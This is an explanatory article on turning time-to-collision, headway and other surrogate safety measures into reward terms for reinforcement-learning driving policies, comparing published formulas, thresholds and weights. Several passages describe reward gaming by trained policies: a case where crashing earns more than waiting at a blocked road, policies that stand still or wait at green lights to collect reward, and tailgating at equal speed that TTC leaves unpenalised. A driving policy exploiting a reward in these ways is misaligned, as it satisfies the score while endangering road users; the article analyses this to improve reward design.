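# Time-to-collision and other surrogate safety measures as reward terms for driving policies

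## What do surrogate safety measures measure, and why are they put into driving rewards?

A surrogate safety measure is a number, computed from the motion of road users, that serves as a proxy for crash risk when crashes are too rare to count. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. Traffic engineers have used such measures since the early 1970s to find dangerous junctions without waiting for crashes. Researchers who train automated vehicles with reinforcement learning now include them in the reward, the score that training maximises, to penalise a low TTC, a short following gap or too little room to stop.

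### Learning to drive from a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a score. Take a car on a motorway behind a slower lorry. Ten times a second the program receives a description of the situation, the state: its own speed, the lorry's speed and the gap between them. It then picks an action, here an amount of acceleration or braking. The rule that chooses an action in each state is the policy, usually a neural network. The car under its control is the ego vehicle, the lorry ahead is the leader, and any vehicle behind is the follower. After each step comes a reward, for instance a small positive amount for distance covered and −100 for a collision. The return is the sum of these rewards over a drive, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. Most methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly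 below one:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a collision penalty of 100 is discounted to about 61 (100 × 0.99⁵⁰) five seconds before the collision, when braking would still help.

The simplest way to reward safety is a fixed penalty for a collision and nothing otherwise. Under this scheme, a car that brakes late and stops twenty centimetres behind a lorry earns the same safety reward, zero, as one that slows early and stays forty metres back. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same general criticism of collision-only rewards and add that they penalise a minor bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Learning from such a reward is also slow. An untrained policy crashes often, so the penalty is informative at first, but as the policy improves, crashes become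 rarer and each further correction takes more simulated driving. The penalty also comes only at the moment of impact, while the mistake may have happened fifty actions earlier.

The usual remedy is reward shaping. The designer starts with the true reward, which measures the desired outcomes, such as arriving without a crash, and adds reward for behaviour thought to lead to them. The policy then gets feedback at every step, not only after a rare crash. For example, a penalty that begins when time-to-collision (TTC) drops below a threshold can distinguish late braking from early braking on the first drive, whether or not there is a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term such as TTC or headway. Potential-based shaping, a special form, adds only the change in a fixed function of the state and so leaves the best policy unchanged. An ordinary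 TTC penalty doesn't have this guarantee.

### Five measures, one lorry

In the example, the ego vehicle travels at v = 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the lorry at u = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a gap of s = 30 m between bumpers. For the measure that involves hard braking, both vehicles brake at b = 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts after τ = 1 s. The last row of the table uses a different scene, a junction where another car clears the crossing point 12.0 seconds into the recording and the ego vehicle reaches it at 13.4 seconds.

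| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | Time until the two collide at present speed and heading | s / (v − u) if v > u, otherwise infinite | 30 / 5 = 6 s |
| Time headway | Time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the leader is now | s / v | 30 / 25 = 1.2 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | Steady braking that just prevents contact if the leader holds its speed | (v − u)² / 2s | 25 / 60 ≈ 0.42 m/s² |
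| Safe-distance margin | Actual gap minus the gap needed to stop safely if the leader brakes hard | s − (vτ + v²/2b − u²/2b) | 30 − 43.75 = −13.75 m |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time between one road user leaving a shared area and another entering it | entry time of the second − exit time of the first | 13.4 − 12.0 = 1.4 s |

The TTC formula in the table is the car-following case of a more general definition. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines TTC as the earliest future moment at which the predicted positions of two road users coincide, or infinity if they never do. The prediction can use any model of motion, though constant speed is the common choice. The safe-distance margin in the table has the same form as an older indicator, PICUD, which is the gap that would remain if both vehicles braked as hard as they could. *Comparative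 assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examines PICUD.

The four measures for the motorway example conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what the lorry will do next. A TTC of six seconds is comfortable, and the needed deceleration of 0.42 m/s² is about what a driver gets by easing off the accelerator. But the margin is almost fourteen metres short, so if the lorry braked hard, the car would hit it. TTC and the needed deceleration assume the lorry holds its speed, the margin assumes it brakes as hard as possible, and headway leaves out its speed altogether. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing an assumption about other people's driving. Abouelazm and colleagues report a preference for TTC over headway and distance because a small TTC always marks a situation that needs an immediate response,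 while a short headway may not. That is a fair point about low values, but the lorry example shows that a high TTC doesn't prove the car is safe.

PET is known only once both road users have passed, which is fine for analyzing recorded traffic. But a reward computed ten times a second needs a predicted version. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues obtain one by recomputing PET at every time step, assuming that speeds stay constant.

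### Made for watching drivers

These measures grew out of traffic-conflict research, the study of encounters that nearly end in a crash. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, write that the field is usually traced to work by Perkins and Harris in 1968. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed time-to-collision (TTC) as the unit of a scale for detecting near misses objectively. During an encounter, TTC falls as the vehicles approach, reaches a minimum, and rises once somebody brakes or swerves. Hayward used the minimum to measure how close the encounter had come to a crash. Swedish researchers preferred the value when evasive action begins, and at first counted a conflict as serious if that value was under 1.5 seconds.

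The 1.5-second rule came from urban junctions. The researchers found that at rural junctions they had to consider speed as well as TTC, because the same TTC requires harder braking at a higher closing speed. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires mild braking of about 1.7 m/s², while a closing speed of 20 m/s requires an emergency stop at 6.7 m/s².

The method has always appealed to analysts for statistical reasons. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at signalised junctions, restates the premise that conflicts and crashes share failure mechanisms, and that conflicts happen far more often, so an analyst can learn from them sooner. The method did not require drivers to aim for a particular value of the measure, and a motorist filmed in 1975 was not trying to keep TTC above 1.5 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues list the objective function of a driving system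 among the present uses of such measures, but they warn that the traditional ones, including TTC, were designed mainly to analyse human behaviour, and that engineers should select and adapt them with great care.

### How well do the measures track crashes?

*In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* reviewed five studies that compared TTC-based indicators with accidents, and all five reported a strong correlation. Most studies of PET also found a correlation, but one found none, and its researcher dropped the measure. The review found no validation studies of indicators based on deceleration. The five TTC results are not fully independent, since two draw on the same older data, and only one of the five studies focused on pedestrians. According to the review, the studies are also hard to compare because they differ so much in method, number of sites and length of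 observation.

Davis and colleagues describe a more mixed picture for traffic conflicts in general. Some early graphs show crashes rising with conflicts, but two more comprehensive studies from the mid-1980s included instances where crashes rose with conflicts, fell with them or bore no relation to them. One explanation starts from a simple identity:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crashes per conflict

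Early Swedish work at urban junctions found on the order of one crash for every hundred thousand serious conflicts, a ratio of 10⁻⁵. Conflict counts predict crashes only if this ratio is stable, and a study that mixes mild and severe conflicts may never find a stable ratio. Davis and colleagues use a formal causal model to show that the ratio depends on how well the people involved brake and swerve to avoid a crash. A driving policy that reacts faster than a person, or fails where a person would not, will therefore have its own ratio at the same TTC, and the human ratio may not apply to it. This is an inference from the model rather than a result measured on trained policies.

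More recent papers describe roughly the same limits. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, notes that countless encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Guo, Klauer and McGill (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, likewise found near-crashes useful as a substitute when a study of everyday driving is too small to record enough crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on road segments, says a valid substitute must share a similar causal mechanism with crashes and correlate strongly with them in frequency. The causal condition matters more for a reward term, because training will change the frequencies.

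Another problem is that much of the validation work compares sites, asking whether places with many conflicts also have many crashes, while a reward has to be right about individual moments. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*. They simulated many trips, some ending in crashes, and identified in hindsight the moment after which no manoeuvre by the ego vehicle could have prevented the collision. A good measure should raise an alarm by that moment and raise none on trips without a crash. They compared TTC with two measures that assume the ego vehicle can take evasive action. The one that also assumes worst-case behaviour from other vehicles caught the largest share of dangerous moments, and the other had the best accuracy.

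Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) used real events in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*. Their neural network learns from ordinary driving how much space road users normally keep in a given context, and scores an encounter by how far the spacing falls short of that. On 2,591 crashes and near-crashes from an American driving study, a basic version gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds, and the approach beat existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing encounters. Some measures therefore detect danger better than plain TTC. However, both studies test how well a measure warns of danger in driving that the measure did not influence.

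### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. A proxy usually tracks a goal only under the conditions in which the link was observed. Human drivers with a low TTC are often inattentive or in a hurry, which is part of why low TTC goes with crashes. A policy in training has no such habits and moves towards whatever behaviour raises the return, including behaviour that raises TTC without reducing the danger. For example, a car that sits five metres behind the lorry at exactly the lorry's speed has an infinite TTC but a headway of a quarter of a second. Whether trained policies do such things is an empirical question, but badly balanced rewards can favour perverse behaviour in theory. Abouelazm and colleagues recount a case from Knox and co-workers in which an obstacle blocks the road and the reward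 penalises lost time. If the wait is long enough, the accumulated time penalty exceeds the collision penalty, and crashing gives the higher return.

### How common the terms are

Collision penalties remain far more common than surrogate terms. Abouelazm and colleagues cite twelve works that use a plain collision penalty and three that use TTC. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about a hundred papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It lists some seventy with a collision term, two with a TTC penalty, one with a headway reward, and a handful that reward distance from the vehicle ahead or from nearby obstacles. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also says that only a few studies add near-miss, TTC or headway terms. These counts probably understate the use of surrogate terms in car-following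 research, much of which does not need a simulator as elaborate as CARLA.

The terms are nonetheless a standard option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists TTC, headway, relative distance and collision penalties as the ways designers represent safety. New systems still use them. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) uses both a TTC penalty and a separate collision term to train connected vehicles to cross a junction. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds its reward from TTC, headway and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), and takes all three from a car-following reward that Zhu and colleagues published in 2020.

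## How is a surrogate measure turned into a reward term?

A designer who wants to penalise a low TTC has to decide where the penalty begins, how fast it grows, and how heavily to weight it relative to progress and comfort. Published rewards differ widely on all three, so the penalty for a near miss can be smaller than the reward for driving on in one formula and as large as the penalty for a crash in another.

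### A logarithm below a limit

A form that several later papers borrow comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to control a car's speed behind a leader. Ten times a second the policy receives the car's own speed, the gap and the speed difference, and it outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². The reward adds a TTC term and a headway term and subtracts a jerk term, each with a weight of 1:

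TTC term = ln(TTC / 7) if TTC is between 0 and 7 seconds, otherwise 0

headway term = height of a lognormal curve (μ = 0.4226, σ = 0.4365) at the current headway

jerk term = jerk² / 3600

When TTC is below seven seconds, TTC/7 is less than one, so its logarithm is negative. The penalty grows without limit as TTC approaches zero, which Zhu and colleagues describe as severe punishment for near-crashes. But it grows slowly, reaching only 4.25 at a TTC of 0.1 seconds, one time step from contact. The reward has no separate collision term, so this penalty is the main deterrent against hitting the car ahead.

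The headway term is a bonus based on a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve for quantities that cannot be negative, which Zhu and colleagues fitted to the headways of human drivers. The bonus peaks at about 0.65 near 1.3 seconds and falls to 0.38 at two seconds and 0.07 at half a second. They count it as an efficiency term because short headways let a road carry more cars. A policy therefore receives a larger bonus at 1.3 seconds than at two, although several American driver-training programmes teach that following at less than two seconds is hard to do safely.

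In the example of the car and the lorry, with a TTC of 6 seconds and a headway of 1.2 seconds, the car loses 0.15 for TTC and gains 0.65 for headway. At steady speed the jerk term is zero, so the reward is about +0.50 per step. The car could raise the reward to its maximum by slowing to the lorry's speed and following 26 metres behind.

The seven-second limit comes from traffic data. Published thresholds disagreed, ranging from 1.5 to 5 seconds, so Zhu and colleagues took 1,341 car-following events, each longer than 15 seconds, from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks. The tracks cover about 500 metres of Interstate 80 near San Francisco on one April afternoon in 2005. The team set the limit at the 10th percentile of the TTC readings, so it marks the most urgent tenth of ordinary driving in rush-hour traffic. It does not measure how often such moments end in a crash, and a different road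 would probably yield a different number.

The trained policy did well on the measures its reward targeted. Its lowest TTC fell below 5 seconds in about 8% of events, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers in the same data. It kept headways between one and two seconds, while the drivers' ranged from zero to six, and its jerk stayed within ±5 m/s³, compared with ±10 for the drivers. But the study compared the policy only with human drivers. Without a run that leaves out the TTC term, that term's effect cannot be separated from the effect of the headway bonus, or from the advantage of a controller that reacts every tenth of a second and is never distracted. The lead vehicle also replayed its recorded motion throughout, and Zhu and colleagues chose the final policy by its reward on the test events.

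### An inverse penalty with a ceiling

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, use a different curve. Theirs is a different group, and their paper presents a simulator that runs many traffic scenes in parallel on one graphics processor. The penalty is proportional to one divided by TTC, with two limits to stop it from exploding:

penalty = min(0.10 / max(TTC, 0.5), 0.35)

The TTC here is the lowest one between the ego vehicle and any of its neighbours. The inner limit treats any TTC under 0.5 seconds as 0.5 seconds, and the outer limit caps the penalty at 0.35. With these constants the cap never takes effect, because the penalty can't exceed 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. The cap on a related term, which penalises heading for the edge of the road, never takes effect either, because that penalty is at most 0.14 and its cap is 0.40.

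The table gives both forms as they enter the reward. The slope is the gain in reward per extra second of TTC.

| TTC | Logarithmic term | Slope | Capped inverse term | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.017 | 0.003 |
| 3 s | −0.85 | 0.33 | −0.033 | 0.011 |
| 1 s | −1.95 | 1.00 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 s | −3.33 | 4.00 | −0.200 | 0 |

As TTC falls from six seconds to one, the logarithm's slope grows sixfold and the inverse's grows 36-fold. Relative to its size, the inverse form therefore changes more steeply near danger and less steeply during mild approaches. Below half a second, the logarithm keeps getting steeper but the inverse form is flat, so a car at 0.2 seconds gets no immediate benefit from returning to 0.4. This may matter little, because a crash is often unavoidable at such values. The inverse form also has no threshold, so it still subtracts 0.01 per step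 at a TTC of ten seconds.

The size of a TTC penalty means little without comparing it to the rest of the reward. In the car-following reward, the TTC penalty cancels the largest possible headway bonus at a TTC of about 3.7 seconds, so below that value the policy has a net loss even with perfect spacing. *SceneFactory* gives 2 points per metre of progress along the route, and its policy acts 30 times a second. A car at 10 m/s therefore receives 0.67 points per step, more than three times the largest TTC penalty. This comparison somewhat overstates the incentive to keep up speed, because a car that slows down can still cover those metres later. But the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a one-second delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about a quarter.

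The TTC term looks stronger when compared with the collision penalty, because a full second at a TTC of 0.5 seconds or less subtracts 30 × 0.20 = 6 points, the same as a collision. But a collision also ends the drive, which removes the chance to earn 45 points for reaching the goal.

*SceneFactory* does not test the term separately, but it does report the highest deceleration needed to avoid a crash in each drive. On dry asphalt, this averaged 37 m/s² for one policy and 50 m/s² for another, compared with a standard highway threshold of 3.4 m/s². The needed deceleration rises sharply as a gap approaches zero, and the evaluation let cars keep driving after contact, so a few collisions may account for much of the average. Still, the figures provide no evidence that such a light penalty kept the cars well apart.

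### A fixed charge for crossing a line

The simplest reward term is a fixed penalty whenever TTC is below a threshold, no matter how far below. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds such a term to an older reward for city driving in CARLA. Whenever the TTC to a vehicle in front falls below the threshold, the reward drops by 200, the same amount as for a collision. The older reward gives one point per step for each m/s of forward speed, up to a desired speed of 8 m/s, and penalizes higher speeds. One step below the threshold therefore cancels the speed reward from 25 steps at the desired speed.

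A fixed penalty for a TTC below a threshold has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold. The policy can still learn to avoid crossing it, because reinforcement learning also estimates the future return from each state, and states that tend to lead to a crossing acquire a low estimate before the car gets there. Once the car is below the threshold, it gains by getting back above it sooner, but the penalty is the same for a TTC of one second as for two seconds if both are below the threshold.

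The size of the penalty raises a different problem. As written, the formula applies the 200-point penalty at every step, so a near miss that lasts ten steps is penalised as much as ten collisions. If a crash ended the drive, crashing at once could then bring a smaller total penalty, as in the blocked-road case from Knox and co-workers. This follows from the arithmetic alone, and Tang and colleagues report no such behaviour. They also give no value for the front threshold, which makes the term hard to reproduce. Their main text describes a second term, with a weight of 50, as a TTC to vehicles at the side, but the appendix describes it as a constraint on smooth steering.

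### Shrinking the reward for progress

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, do without a separate TTC penalty. Their reward pays for the share of the route that the car covers in each step, and multiplies this by factors between 0 and 1:

reward = progress × (product of all penalty factors) − terminal penalty

Progress adds up to 100 points over a complete route. A TTC violation sets one of the factors to 0.5, which halves the points per metre. The TTC check is in effect a yes-or-no test with a threshold of one second. The program projects all road users forward at constant speed for one second, in five steps of 200 milliseconds, and records a violation if the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another.

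The reward stays halved long after the violation ends. In CARLA the halving covers the next 500 simulator steps, which is 50 seconds at the ten steps per second that Jaeger and colleagues use in training. In nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic, it lasts until the end of the 15-second scene. The trained CARLA policy averages 16.4 km/h, so it covers about 228 metres in 50 seconds. On a one-kilometre training route that distance earns 23 points, and a violation removes roughly 11 of them. A collision ends the drive, so the policy loses all the reward for the remaining progress, plus one point. Because the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 50 seconds away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so the penalty is effectively permanent in training.

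With this penalty length, the factor in nuPlan stays at 0.5 to the end after the first violation, so a second violation adds no further penalty. The policy would have difficulty exploiting this because it has no input that distinguishes penalised stretches from ordinary ones. Jaeger and colleagues give the remaining penalty time only to the network that estimates future reward during training.

Multiplying the reward terms, rather than adding them, prevents a policy from earning reward by standing still. A parked car can get full marks for TTC, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, but its progress is zero, so the product is zero. The factor applied for breaking a soft rule must stay above zero because an untrained policy breaks these rules constantly, and it would have nothing to learn from if each violation cancelled the whole reward.

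*CaRL* reports no comparison that removes only the TTC factor. The closest is a nuPlan variant whose reward adds the TTC, comfort and speed-limit terms to progress, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. With replayed traffic, that score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 out of 100. Its TTC component rose from 92.0 to 93.5 and its comfort component from 89.1 to 97.1, but its collision-avoidance component fell from 97.4 to 97.2, so the better TTC score did not bring fewer collisions. This variant also trained on twice as much data (a billion samples), so the gain cannot be attributed to the change in the reward's form alone.

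In CARLA, the additive version drove worse in preliminary runs. The policy got stuck standing still, which gets the highest possible scores for speed, comfort and TTC. In nuPlan, scenes begin at the human driver's speed, so a policy cannot start out standing still, and other traffic may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive form only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

### Ramps on distance

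Some designers leave TTC aside and penalise the gap itself along a straight line. Gurses, Buyukdemirci and Yildiz (2023), in *Developing Driving Strategies Efficiently*, trained policies to merge from a ramp onto a motorway. Their term is 0 when the vehicle ahead is at least 23.3 metres away and −1 when it is closer than 3.9 metres, with a linear ramp in between:

distance term = (gap − 23.3) / (23.3 − 3.9)

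A gap of 13.6 metres gives a reward of −0.5, and each metre lost anywhere on the ramp lowers the reward by about 0.05. The term does not depend on closing speed, so a ten-metre gap gets the same penalty whether the car ahead is pulling away or braking. It also does not depend on the following car's speed. At 9 m/s, the average in the data behind the term, a gap of 23.3 metres is a headway of 2.6 seconds, but at 25 m/s it is less than one second. A ramp on headway would account for the following car's speed but not for closing speed.

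A ramp can also enter the reward indirectly, through a target speed. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive, an earlier planner trained by reinforcement learning, as a baseline for their own. Its target speed behind another vehicle is 80% of the speed limit at gaps of 20.5 metres or more and falls linearly to zero at 8 metres. The reward drops as the actual speed moves above or below the target. With a limit of 50 km/h, a car 14 metres behind another has a target speed of about 19 km/h and loses the same reward for driving 10 km/h slower or faster. Unlike a plain penalty, this form also discourages excess caution, but it builds the designer's rule for safe speed into the reward, and the policy learns that rule even if it is poor.

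### Where to put the threshold

Gurses and colleagues took their constants from the same motorway recording as Zhu and colleagues. They started the penalty at the average gap, so a large part of normal human following counts as too close. Zhu and colleagues started theirs at the lowest tenth of TTC values. Both limits are based on data, but the choice of percentile is a judgement about how much of human driving a policy should avoid.

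Published TTC limits vary widely. *SAINT-ACC* (Das and Won, 2021) reports a limit of 4 seconds for the 2020 journal version of the car-following reward, 7 seconds for the 2019 version, and 1.8 seconds for a lane-changing policy by Alizadeh and co-workers. *CaRL* uses a one-second forecast.

In the logarithmic form, ln(TTC/7) equals ln(TTC) − ln(7), so lowering the limit from 7 to 4 seconds shifts the curve up by ln(7/4), or 0.56, without changing its slope at any TTC below 4 seconds. The penalty falls from 0.85 to 0.29 at a TTC of 3 seconds, and from 1.95 to 1.39 at 1 second. The lower limit also removes the penalty between 4 and 7 seconds, but below 4 seconds an extra tenth of a second of TTC still raises the reward by as much as before.

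Das and Won tested the effect of the threshold by varying it in the car-following reward and simulating a motorway with an on-ramp. They measured safety by counting near-collisions, moments when a car is less than 2.5 metres behind another and still closing in. Lowering the threshold increased both near-collisions and average speed. In some cases they could gain speed with little loss of safety, which suggested to them that the best threshold depends on the traffic.

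Their system, SAINT-ACC, therefore adjusts the threshold as it drives. It consists of two learned policies. One picks the threshold from 21 values between 0 and 10 seconds. The other sets the following gap, anywhere from 1 to 25 metres, once a second. The safety part of the second policy's reward is

safety term = sum of ln(TTC of each vehicle / current threshold)

over the vehicles on that stretch of road, with no penalty for a TTC above the threshold. The sum takes in other vehicles as well as the ego vehicle, which is unusual.

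A driving policy that could choose its own TTC threshold would set it to zero and never be penalized. Das and Won prevent this by giving the policy that sets the threshold its own reward, which treats the threshold as an alarm. The threshold policy loses 1 point for each false alarm (TTC below the threshold without a near-collision), 2 for each missed near-collision and 10 for each actual crash. Most of this feedback comes from near-collisions, so the system largely tunes the TTC threshold to agree with another surrogate measure.

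With the on-ramp, SAINT-ACC had on average 17.5% fewer near-collisions than the version with a fixed 4-second limit, or about seven fewer per run. The reduction ranged from 2.6% to 42.4%, depending on the share of cars using the system. The two versions also differ in their efficiency terms and in whether they count other vehicles' TTC, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the threshold. When Das and Won ran their system without the threshold policy, it improved traffic flow, safety and comfort only a little. Adjusting the threshold therefore probably helps, at least in this simulator.

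### How designers set the weights

The influence of a reward term depends on its scale as well as its weight, and the scale often comes from a technical detail. Zhu and colleagues and Das and Won both give every term a weight of 1 and divide squared jerk by its largest possible value. With ten decisions a second, acceleration can swing from −3 to 3 m/s² in a tenth of a second, so the largest jerk is 60 m/s³ and the divisor is 3600. With one decision a second and slightly tighter limits on acceleration, the largest jerk is 5.2 m/s³ and the divisor is 27. A jerk of 5 m/s³ therefore brings a penalty of 0.007 in the first reward and 0.92 in the second. In the first, comfort hardly counts next to a headway bonus of 0.65, despite the equal weights.

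The step rate also affects the balance between the TTC penalty and the collision penalty, because the TTC penalty accumulates at every step while the collision penalty applies once. If a designer raises the rate from ten steps a second to thirty and leaves the constants alone, a second of low TTC is penalized three times as heavily relative to a crash. Using a formula from another paper at a different step rate therefore changes this balance.

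No theory gives the right values, so designers usually train a policy, look at how it drives, change a weight and train again. They lower the TTC weight if the car is too timid and raise it if the car tailgates. Das and Won determined the 1, 2 and 10 of their alarm reward "through numerous simulations". *SceneFactory* has ten reward terms, whose weights took "extensive iteration" to tune. The resulting values fit one simulator, one range of speeds and one training method, and there is little reason to expect them to work in other settings.

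Jaeger and colleagues show how fragile such a balance can be. They compared their product with the reward of Roach, an earlier planner, which sums separate terms such as speed, position and orientation. Early in training, the Roach policy sometimes waited at green lights, because standing at a red light earned a steady reward for correct speed and the next red would come soon. The comparison also depended on mini-batch size, the number of samples used in each network update. At 256 samples, the summed reward led to a CARLA driving score of 34 out of 100 and the product to 21. At 1,024 samples, the score with the summed reward fell to 2 and the score with the product rose to 38.

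## Which dangerous situations do these terms leave unpenalised?

Raising a penalty's weight has no effect where the penalty is zero. On one busy expressway, TTC was infinite in half of all car-following, so a TTC term would have contributed nothing in those cases at any weight. A headway bonus can be at its maximum while the car is closing fast on the one ahead. These omissions follow from the formulas, so they affect any policy trained with them.

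### Following closely at equal speed

When the ego vehicle is no faster than the vehicle ahead, TTC is infinite and a TTC penalty is zero at every distance. Unless another term rewards a longer gap, the policy can tailgate without penalty until the vehicle ahead brakes.

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, analysed 745,540 video frames of car-following on a stretch of expressway in Nanjing where lanes merge. In 51.2% of the frames, the follower was no faster than its leader, so its TTC was infinite. Laughter calculated that in 7.6% of these infinite-TTC frames, the two cars would collide if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower braked equally hard after a one-second reaction time.

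The calculated collision rate was 14.7% over all frames, which implies about 22% where the follower was closing in. A finite TTC therefore marks the riskier half of the traffic, but about a quarter of the calculated collisions come from the other half. The recording contains no crashes, so these figures are all calculated, and they depend heavily on the assumed braking and reaction time. Across 27 combinations of these assumptions, the share of collisions among frames that TTC rates as safe ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%, with a median near 15%.

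### A leader about to brake

Because TTC assumes constant speeds, it starts to fall only after the leader begins to slow down. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s². After t seconds, the closing speed is 6t m/s and the gap is 30 − 3t² metres. TTC drops below 7 seconds after 0.7 seconds, below 4 seconds after 1.1 seconds, and below 1.5 seconds after 2 seconds. If the follower can also brake at 6 m/s², it has to start within one second to avoid a crash. A penalty with a 7-second threshold therefore begins in time, but one with a 4-second threshold begins 0.1 seconds too late, and one with a 1.5-second threshold begins 1 second too late.

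A policy can learn to brake before the penalty begins, but only if its training includes lead vehicles that brake hard, and these are rare in recorded traffic.

Sultan and McDonald, in *Assessing The Safety Benefit of Automatic Collision Avoidance Systems*, found a similar delay on a test track in the early 2000s. Six drivers followed a towed dummy car that braked to a stop at 0.65 to 0.95 g. In all but two cases they began to respond before TTC fell to 4 seconds, and a warning at that value would have come at least half a second late. The headway when the leader started braking mattered most. On the fitted line, a driver half a second behind had to brake about 30% harder than the leader, and a driver two seconds behind had to brake about a third less hard. The sample is small, and the drivers were probably more alert than usual.

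TTC also leaves out the ego vehicle's acceleration. A car accelerating into a gap has an infinite TTC until it is faster than its leader. In a simulation by Laughter, with gaps of 12 to 20 metres and a leader braking at 6 m/s², the share of followers that hit the leader rose from 22% to 60% as their initial acceleration increased. The size of this effect depends on the simulated drivers, and no followers crashed with the driver model's default settings, which keep very long gaps.

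### Crossing and turning traffic

At a junction, TTC can miss a conflict because it assumes constant speeds. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's, the other car is 50 metres from it, and both travel at 10 m/s. At those speeds they would reach the point after 4 and 5 seconds without touching, so TTC is infinite. If the other driver accelerates at a gentle 1 m/s², that car arrives after 4.1 seconds and the two collide.

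According to Westhofen and colleagues, time-to-collision (TTC) often misses danger between vehicles whose paths cross, because a prediction that treats the vehicles as points rarely puts both at the same place at the same moment. Using the vehicles' outlines and predicting several possible trajectories for each both help, but Westhofen and colleagues expect this to solve only part of the problem and advise against relying on TTC alone at urban junctions.

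Some TTC formulas avoid the infinity but give low values in safe situations. *HERMES* divides the straight-line distance between two approaching road users by their relative speed, which gives 64 / 14.1 = 4.5 seconds in the junction example instead of infinity. But it also gives about 2 seconds for two cars 60 metres apart that are driving towards each other at 15 m/s each, even though they are in separate lanes and will pass safely. As a reward term, this formula would penalise ordinary two-way traffic. *HERMES* uses it to predict conflicts in recorded traffic, and notes that it may not fully represent turning, crossing or evasive manoeuvres.

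The crash and near-crash data of Jiao and colleagues show the same weakness in real events. They tested a version of TTC that takes the smaller of the lengthwise and sideways values. For rear-end events, one alarm threshold caught at least 80% of the dangerous encounters, and 93% of its alarms were correct. No threshold caught 80% in any of three other groups: 93 crossing and turning events, 29 merging events, and 31 events with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. These groups are small, but the failure is consistent with a measure that is infinite in many such scenes. *Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) similarly criticises TTC and distance rewards for often missing multi-vehicle interactions as they unfold.

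### Equal scores for unequal danger

A TTC threshold makes every state above it score the same. This matters more at higher closing speeds, where the same TTC requires harder braking.

Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, start their TTC penalty at 4 seconds. At their speed limit of 15 m/s, a car approaching a stopped vehicle with a TTC of 4 seconds needs to brake at 1.9 m/s², just under the 2 m/s² they count as comfortable, so the unpenalised states are fairly harmless. At 30 m/s, the same threshold would leave a state unpenalised until it required braking at 3.75 m/s².

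States below the threshold can also receive the same penalty when one is more dangerous than the other. At a TTC of 3 seconds, the TTC term of Zhu and colleagues is the same for a car closing at 10 m/s as for one closing at 30 m/s on a stationary queue. The first car needs to brake at 1.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, and the second at 5 m/s². The policy can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting the queue.

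### What headway leaves out

Headway, unlike TTC, registers tailgating at equal speed. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* reports, from an earlier comparison by Vogel, that a short headway indicates a potential danger even when TTC is undefined, while a low TTC indicates a conflict already under way. But headway ignores the leader's speed, so a headway of 1.3 seconds receives the same bonus whether the car ahead is matching the follower's speed or has almost stopped.

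Headway also breaks down at low speed, because it divides by a speed that approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues include the leader's length in the distance, so a car moving at 1 m/s, two metres behind a five-metre leader, has a headway of 7 seconds and earns practically no bonus. To earn the full bonus at that speed, its front bumper would have to be 1.3 metres behind the leader's front bumper, so the two cars would overlap. The ideal headway behind this leader is physically impossible below about 4 m/s.

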